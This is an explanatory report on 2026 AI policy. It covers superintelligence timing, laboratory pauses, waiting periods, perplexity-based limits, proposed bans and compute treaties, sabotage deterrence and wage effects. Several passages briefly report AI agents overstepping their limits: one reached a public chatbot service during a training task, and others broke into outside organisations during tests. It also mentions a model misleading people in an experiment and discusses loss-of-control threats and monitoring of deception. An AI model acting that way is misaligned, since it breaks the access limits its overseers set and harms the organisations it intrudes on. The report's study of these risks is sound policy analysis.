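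This simple model ignores the value of the years that people live before the launch. In Bostrom's fuller models, life after superintelligence can be better as well as longer, which strengthens the case against waiting. The models can also discount distant years or value each extra year of healthy life less than the one before, and either change makes gambling for a very long life less attractive. Giving extra weight to the people who are worst off favours an earlier launch. Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the models' settings, his best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduces.

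A late pause fits Bostrom's observation from 2014, because researchers can learn more from a nearly finished system than from an imagined one. But the developer would have to recognise the right moment and stop just when the system had become most valuable. An unreleased system may already be designing its successor. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For example, if laboratories stopped training but kept buying chips, capability might jump when training resumed.

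The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and expects superintelligence to affect his own chance of reaching 65, calls accelerating AI under present conditions "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. He and Bostrom disagree partly about whom to count. If future generations matter as much as people alive today, extinction is vastly worse than the deaths that occur during a delay, and the best delay is much longer. Bostrom introduced the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by advising readers not to fixate on the numbers, and he left the impersonal view, which includes future people, for later work. Replying to a comment on the paper, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. He noted that even within that stance, people's concern for their children favours a later date, while concern for their parents favours an earlier one.

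Bostrom makes a good case against indefinite delay, at least for people alive today, but he can't tell a government how many years to wait, because nobody knows *p* or *r*. Supporters of delay also need to explain what would make AI safer in the time gained. The table shows that, at a fixed starting risk, more productive safety research alone can change the recommended delay from none to eight years.

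### The laboratories' pauses in 2026

Laboratories began slowing some of their own work before any law required it. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said in a statement on 30 November that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In one incident around that time, an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

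Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

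Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the time to move dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow, and to fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, harder to steal. This is evidence that a laboratory can make good use of a short delay. However, the number of security issues does not measure their severity, and fixing them does not show that the next model will be better aligned. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to regard the delay as ruinous.

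It is harder to tell how much the company really slowed down. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in late October and described it as protection against theft. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the prospectus as saying that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. Without seeing the company's earlier internal schedules, outsiders can't tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. January will provide a better test if the company explains what had to improve before training could start and lets an independent evaluator check that it did.

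### Amodei's speed limit

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used the time to improve alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress among democracies, and seeking an agreement with China while restricting its access to advanced chips. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier:

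1. A company assesses the risks before it trains a frontier model or uses it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test each model, and regulators can block its training, internal use or release.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do inside banks.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more capable model for research on improving future models.
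5. A company may not train or deploy models above set capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

It matters that the waiting period covers internal use, because recursive self-improvement could happen without a company releasing anything. A laboratory that has just trained a better model would have to study it before using it to design the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

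Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself by waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei thinks even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and says the company may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He calls such measures experiments, as Parekh notes, so Anthropic could also drop them.

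Withholding the newest model for a legal waiting period will gain little time unless that model contributes a lot to research. METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that it might. For the waiting period to work, regulators must also be able to tell safety research from capability research, which is difficult. For example, if a laboratory uses a model in its waiting period to find out why another model gives unreliable answers, the result may help people monitor AI and also improve the next model. Evaluators would need to see which models worked on which projects and what happened to the results.

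Several signs could show that the law was failing. The pace of improvement might keep rising after it took effect, or laboratories might classify more and more of their research as safety work. A company might also describe each new model as only slightly better than the last, so that no single step triggered the wait. Even if companies obeyed the rule, the wait would add little safety if evaluators found the same flaws after 90 days as on the first day.

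Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that they are strong enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a company could file the required risk reports without taking them seriously, and that tests achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. He also says that evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access that laboratories promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Limited access also weakens the other principles, since outsiders could not enforce a waiting period they could not observe. Other critics want more than a slowdown. Representative Casar responded to the essay by renewing his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

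Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes the opposite criticism. He objects that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. Congress could reduce this danger by publishing the tests, giving companies a right of appeal and dividing responsibility between agencies. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, is narrower. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would be useful in an emergency, but it would not slow the steady succession of models that concerns Amodei.

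### How much time a waiting period adds

A 90-day wait before using each new model delays each generation by less than 90 days, because the laboratory can keep using the previous model. Suppose a laboratory builds a new model every four months, and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. Research also becomes 1.5 times as hard with each generation, so the interval stays at four months. During the wait, the laboratory does two thirds as much research with the older model as it would have done with the new one, so it loses a third of the 90 days, or 30 days.

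If each model multiplies research speed by *a*, a wait of *w* days adds *w*(1 − 1/*a*) days per generation. The table gives the total for six generations, which would take two years without a wait. It assumes that research always gets harder by the same factor as it gets faster.

| Waiting period | Each model is 1.5 times as fast | Each model is twice as fast | Each model is 10 times as fast | All capability research stops during the wait |
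|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 28 days | 42 days | 76 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 180 days | 324 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 180 days | 270 days | 486 days | 540 days |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore add one to three months over two years, and the 90-day wait six to eighteen. If the law bound only American laboratories and Chinese ones kept their pace, even a six-month delay would use up an American lead at the low end of Amodei's estimate. Chinese progress might also slow if it depends partly on following American models, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

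The rule works less well when generations become shorter than the wait. Suppose instead that research does not get harder and each model doubles the speed of research, so the generations take four months, two months, one month and so on. Without a wait, six generations take just under eight months. A 14-day wait extends this to about nine months, and a 90-day wait to just under thirteen. The waits begin to overlap because the laboratory can build the next model with an older one whose wait is over, while newer models are still in their waiting period.

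A legislature could close this gap by also requiring at least 90 days between the completion of one frontier model and the next. Six generations would then take more than nineteen months. Without a minimum interval, a waiting period gives the least protection in the situation it is meant to prevent. Amodei also wants an agency with the power to extend the wait, which could respond if it noticed in time.

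### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people and asks developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so solving alignment would not remove the need for a limit.

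This requires a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the three tokens that actually follow had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is *e*^1.39, or 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

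In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published scores for the company's models on its internal computer code. He did not specify the base of the logarithm. If he used natural logarithms, the scores convert as follows. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
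|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities appear mainly when pretraining improves, so measuring pretraining may give warning before anyone knows what to test for. He thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring are unlikely to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit that none will cross until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

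He has not named the limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and OpenAI's statement does not specify who would enforce it. A complete rule might forbid anyone to train a model with a log-perplexity below 0.70 on a common test until independent examiners could detect 99 of every 100 planted attempts at deception. Developers could dispute any of these invented numbers and still tell whether someone had broken the rule.

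Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for such a rule, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. It does not measure the gains from letting a model reason before it answers. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became much more capable. A perplexity limit alone would have missed most of that progress. The score also has an unknown floor, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near the floor, smaller improvements in the score may correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

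Comparisons between companies are difficult too, because laboratories use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft overcame these differences by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokens, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819. Laboratories could account for different tokens by measuring predictions per byte of text, but they would still need test data that nobody had trained on and an independent body to run the test. OpenAI's own figures come from private code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

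Setting a limit relative to people is also a problem because a perplexity score has no human reference point. OpenAI's statement does not explain whether "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI. If they do, each new model could raise the limit for its successor, and the limit might never stop anyone.

The proposal could still work if perplexity predicted dangerous abilities reasonably well, other tests detected the abilities it failed to predict, and every leading developer accepted the same limit. If two models with the same score differed greatly in their ability to deceive or hack, the measure would have failed. Repeatedly relaxing the limit without improving monitoring would suggest that the rule had failed. Publishing the scores is worthwhile even if neither developers nor governments adopt a limit, because outsiders could see from a sudden fall in log-perplexity that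 progress had accelerated.

### Plan A and a delay until 2040

Waiting periods might add months, but the AI Futures Project wants about a decade. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario, Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, whereas without the agreement companies would have fully automated AI research in 2030. The scenario is mainly a recommendation, and the organization does not expect governments to carry it out.

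Plan A relies on making AI research public. If every country can see what the leading laboratories are doing, each can check that the others are keeping to the agreed pace. Publication also allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up, so no company or government reaches superintelligence far ahead of the rest. Amodei takes almost the opposite approach. He wants to keep China behind, and Anthropic is moving research into secure clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets.

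Publishing research is risky because a country that secretly broke the agreement would already know the best methods and would need only enough computing power to use them. Governments would therefore have to know where the advanced chips were and what they were being used for. Plan A also has countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side's computing power is vulnerable to the other, so a country that cheated could lose the data centres it needed to benefit.

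Plan A's main assumption is that countries can verify how others use their computing power. Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical bottleneck in AI comparable to enriched uranium. If they are right, secret projects would become easier as training became cheaper. Plan A also requires the American and Chinese governments to change their positions by about 2029. Signs that the plan was failing would include large numbers of chips that inspectors could not locate, models that improved faster than published research could explain, and data centres built to survive an attack.

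The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives, Plans B, C, D and S, which cover the main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence, including not responding. It does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily to reduce the risk. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence that a winner might slow down, because laboratories did slow some of their work, but the pauses lasted weeks and nobody could verify their full effect. Even if the winner succeeded at alignment, a few people, or possibly one, might control the only superintelligences for some months.

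The authors also want critics to apply "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed and plausible story in which a policy succeeds. This is a useful test for the other proposals. A story about OpenAI's limits would have to include a company refusing to stop and someone acting in response. One weakness of the test is that a writer can make an unlikely agreement seem plausible by describing it in detail.

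The case for a ten-year delay depends on the same quantities as in Bostrom's problem. In the simple model above, with 1% of people dying each year and the risk falling by 10% a year, a ten-year delay is best if the initial risk is about 25%. The AI Futures Project thinks that people would probably lose control if the race continued, which implies a higher risk and could justify waiting longer. But if safety work reduced the risk by only 2% a year, an initial risk of 25% would not justify any delay in this model. Supporters of Plan A therefore need to show both that governments could enforce the delay and that a decade of open research would make superintelligence much safer.

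## Deciding whether to forbid superintelligence or deter rivals from building it

A society can forbid superintelligence if it doubts that a delay would make it safe enough. Prohibition is one of the most demanding forms of engagement, because officials have to define what they are forbidding, find out whether anyone is building it, and stop those who are. Waiting periods and Plan A need many of the same inspectors and much of the same knowledge about chips. The main difference is that pacing lets development go ahead by default once a developer has met the conditions or waited long enough, while a prohibition keeps it illegal until somebody persuades the authorities to allow it.

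A government acting alone can forbid superintelligence only where it can enforce the ban. To stop a rival from building it, the government needs either the rival's agreement or a threat that the rival believes.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public buy-in. The organisers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a slightly stricter definition than AI that beats the best humans at nearly all of them. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder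 Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

Both conditions must hold, so neither the public nor scientists could lift the ban alone. But the statement has no test for either condition. A government might ask a standing panel to judge the scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, but the panel would have to reach a view before there was a superintelligence to test. Public buy-in is just as hard to measure. A referendum, a vote in parliament and an opinion poll could give different results, and one country's consent does not cover people elsewhere who would share the risk.

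These gaps are understandable in a text that Hinton and Bannon could both sign. Legislators have to fill them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to The Standard, Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538.

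Its central definition changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that merely matches people is AGI, and a prosecutor might have argued that some chatbots already on sale qualified. The later version covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. People could still dispute whether that means exceeding an average person or the best expert.

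A separate test covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. An AI that was very good at designing pathogens could meet this test even if it were poor at everything else. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The precursor ban would take effect long before anyone built a superintelligence, and it could reach further than its sponsors intend, since even a model from 2024 misled people in the quiz experiment on persuasion.

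The bill would pause work on advanced AI, which the House version generally defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many operations, and the European Union uses the same threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to CongressDocket.

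During the pause, a company could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that it had not already released. Taken literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw, so the law would need an exception for repairs. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. A president who wanted faster AI could therefore shorten the pause by quickly appointing people who would write lax rules, and one who wanted no AI could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

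Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and obtain approval before releasing it. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. They could also be forcibly dissolved, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

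In early December, the House bill was before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), Sanders plans to reintroduce his then. He will have a Senate majority behind him (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to put the ban, the pause and regulation at the top of their agenda on the first day.

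Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would probably need more than a simple majority to become law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and wants an enforceable deal with China, called for "a more measured approach". In the near term, the bill is more likely to influence what Democrats demand in negotiations than to become law.

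### A treaty that limits computing power

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek an agreement but doesn't specify its terms. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted some. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

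The draft would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and let inspectors monitor them. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit well below the amount used to train the most advanced models to leave a margin for error, because better methods can make a small training run produce a more capable model than its designers expected.

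Members would gather advanced chips into registered facilities that inspectors could visit. The rule would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a group could not easily break it with an unregistered cluster. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories so they could account for new chips from the start.

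Governments cannot detect a better training method by counting chips, so the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. They would enforce that ban through interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan because it restricts what scientists may study as well as what companies may build. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with force.

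Scher and colleagues think their agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they accept that the political will does not exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

### Objections to a ban

The research ban is their answer to the objection that efficiency gains will erode any limit on computing. Suppose building a superintelligence with today's methods would take 10²⁸ operations (an invented figure). The table shows how many years it would take before someone could build one without exceeding a fixed limit, assuming methods become more efficient by a constant factor each year.

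| Limit on a training run | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 22.7 years | 8.4 years | 4 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |

The middle column uses Genewein and colleagues' estimate of how fast algorithms now improve. At that rate, a limit ten times stricter gains only about two years. Slowing the improvement to 1.5-fold a year gains about 14 years under a limit of 10²⁴. A treaty that covers chips but not research would therefore work only temporarily, unless its members kept lowering the limit. At the current rate they would have to cut it by two thirds every year, which would soon affect universities and small firms. The American bill allows yearly adjustments, but the department would face strong commercial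 pressure to raise the limit.

Vague definitions are a more manageable problem. Nobody can prove in advance that a model would outperform humans across most domains, and testing directly whether it could overthrow a government is out of the question. A law can instead use measurable substitutes, such as computing power, scores on specified tests and the share of research that AI does without people. Each substitute will catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Legislators often accept such errors, as they do with speed limits, but a 20-year prison sentence is hard to justify unless people can tell when they are breaking the law.

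Severe penalties may also drive research into secrecy. A company whose own tests show that its model can deceive people has produced evidence against itself, so it may decide to test less. Congress could reduce this danger by protecting companies that promptly report what they find and stop work. Other researchers might move to a country without a ban. For now, work at the frontier is hard to hide because it needs enormous data centres that consume a lot of electricity, but the table suggests how that could change.

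A ban also gives up the benefits of superintelligence. Casar answers that his bill would leave most AI alone, and he expects medical breakthroughs from that AI. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of the computing power at which his bill would begin to apply. But specialised systems will not deliver everything a superintelligence might. Bostrom's argument about people who die while they wait is also stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence make its ban easier to defend on this point. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible will see no benefits to lose, but will still object to the cost of the inspectors and the restrictions on ordinary models.

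### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If rivals will not agree to a ban, a state can try to deter them from building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), sets out this approach. It argues that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before the rival could build a machine that could give it permanent dominance, or that could escape control and endanger everyone. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

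Hendrycks and colleagues think the conditions for this standoff already exist, since large AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. They describe a ladder of escalation that begins with spying on the rival's project. A state can then interfere with the project covertly, and later launch open cyberattacks on it. Physical attacks on data centres come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues consider them probably unnecessary. At the top, the state threatens things unrelated to AI. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this ladder to one another, build data centres far from cities, and eventually allow inspections.

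Deterrence is meant for states, which have something to lose. It does little against terrorists, so the strategy adds nonproliferation. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that AI has no physical bottleneck applies here too. The last part of the strategy is competitiveness, which includes making more chips at home so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply. A country could pursue these measures whether or not it believed in the threat of sabotage.

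### Deterrence as a game

Suppose two states each choose between holding back and racing for superintelligence. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff, and the second is state B's. For now, neither state can sabotage the other.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −20 | −5, −5 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gains 10 by racing and nothing by holding back. If B races, A loses 5 by racing too and 20 by holding back. Both therefore race and lose 5, although neither would lose anything if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

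Now suppose each state always notices a rival's attempt and sabotages it. The state that races loses its investment of 4, and the other state loses 2 by carrying out the sabotage. If both race, each loses 6.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, −4 |
| **A races** | −4, −2 | −6, −6 |

Each state is now better off holding back, whatever the other does, and neither has to sabotage anything. Deterrence is attractive because it achieves this without trust or a treaty. But the result depends on sabotage being certain and accurate.

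Poor visibility alone can undo the standoff. Suppose B holds back and has a probability *q* of discovering and stopping A's project in time. If A races, its expected payoff is 10(1 − *q*) − 4*q*, or 10 − 14*q*. A therefore gains by racing unless *q* is above about 71%. At 50%, A's expected gain is 3, so the standoff collapses. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states can observe each other's projects well enough. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its machines are learning. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not determine how much AI was accelerating research at the company. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less access, although it might steal some of what Anthropic redacted.

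Deterrence can also fail because the red line is unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues worry especially about fully automated AI research, but there is no obvious point at which heavy automation becomes full automation. Suppose that B mistakes ordinary work for a race 30% of the time and sabotages it. A now loses an average of 1.2 by holding back, because B may sabotage it anyway, and B must catch a real race more than 80% of the time to deter one. Frequent mistakes would also give A a reason to hide and fortify its harmless data centres, which would make them look more suspicious.

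The threat of sabotage must also be believable. If B thinks A's project has a probability *w* of giving A dominance, B's expected loss from ignoring it is 20*w*. The loss from sabotage is 2, so B should act if *w* is above 10%. But if sabotage also carries a 10% chance of a war in which each side would lose 100, B's expected loss from sabotage rises to 12, and B should act only if *w* is above 60%. The danger of war would also make racing less attractive to A, if A believed B would act. A government that practises deliberate disregard would put *w* near zero, so it could not convincingly threaten sabotage, and a rival that knew this could race with little fear of it.

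The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on this point. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on a forecast about a technology whose timing experts disagree on by decades. Supporters can fairly reply that nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines too, and that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a strategy about it. If so, governments should still try to make mistakes less likely. Inspections would help because they raise *q* and make false alarms rarer. Without them, deterrence could cause a war instead of preventing one. A treaty would also need inspections, so deterrence is more promising as a way to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one.

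### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two states that matter most for either approach, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, during the week of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Days earlier, Trump had ordered American government documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because he thought that "artificial" made it sound fake. The dialogue could therefore be about any kind of AI.

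Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's aims before he left for a further meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. By then the dialogue had produced an agenda and a promise of further talks, but no ban, limit on computing power, inspection system or agreed red line. None of those four measures was among the aims Bessent listed.

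The incident channel could still be valuable. American AI agents have already broken into outside organisations during tests. If one broke into a Chinese laboratory's network, Beijing might mistake the accident for the start of sabotage, and a prompt warning from Washington could prevent a reprisal. The channel would work only if companies reported incidents to their own government quickly and the other government believed the warning.

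## Preparing incomes, work and public finances

Even if governments delay or forbid superintelligence, less capable AI could replace much paid work. Most households live mainly on wages, and most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. If AI replaces most labour, a country's output may rise while wages and the taxes on them fall, and millions of its citizens could be unable to pay their rent.

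### When wages would rise, stagnate or collapse

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. If the labour share fell from 60% to 50% while output per worker rose by half, the average wage would rise by 25%. If the share fell from 60% to 6%, output per worker would have to rise tenfold to keep the average wage where it was.

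Past automation has often raised wages while lowering the labour share. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that wages peak at a labour share that depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Automation raises wages until the labour share falls to that level, then lowers them. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are still above it, and that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. People still had plenty of tasks to do throughout that period, so the estimates are weak evidence about how wages would respond to AI that could do nearly all tasks.

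AI's effect on wages and on labour's share of income depends largely on how easily employers can replace workers with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of AI to labour when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of AI. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives that more AI lowers the labour share if *σ* is above 1, but lowers the wage only if *σ* is above 1/*α*, where *α* is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. If *α* is a third, wages rise and the labour share falls whenever *σ* is between 1 and 3, but nobody knows what *σ* would be for a superintelligence.

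In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and assume that automation starts with the simplest and moves up. In their model, wages stay high as long as labour is scarce relative to capital. Once automation passes a threshold, too few tasks remain for the workforce, and wages fall steeply because an extra worker is worth no more than the machine that could do the same job. Investment can postpone this by making labour scarce again. Wages can keep rising if there are always enough harder tasks for people to move to, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and AI reaches it.

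Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the long run, when AGI exists and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth cannot do without, from supplementary work, which it can. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, and hospitality and crafts probably are not. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to replicate what each person does, because no employer would pay more. Supplementary work may remain entirely human, but its wages stay below the same cap. In the simplest case, where AI does some of every kind of work,

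output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*) and labour share = *H*/(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replicate all human work, and *A* is the output that one unit of computing power produces. If *Q* and *H* are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If *Q* grows to 9,900, output rises fifty-fold and the labour share falls to 1%, but total wages, *A* × *H*, stay the same. Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI. An accountant's pay could still fall sharply if software needed little computing power to do the same work, however long the accountant had trained.

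Restrepo assumes that AI can control machines well enough to do physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops that assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that engineers often find it harder to automate a toddler's physical skills than abstract reasoning. If machines could never do one essential physical task, workers would keep a fixed share of income and wages would grow with output. This result also depends on a production function in which each input's share of income is constant.

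| Condition | Wages | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can never do one essential physical task | Grow with output | *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* |
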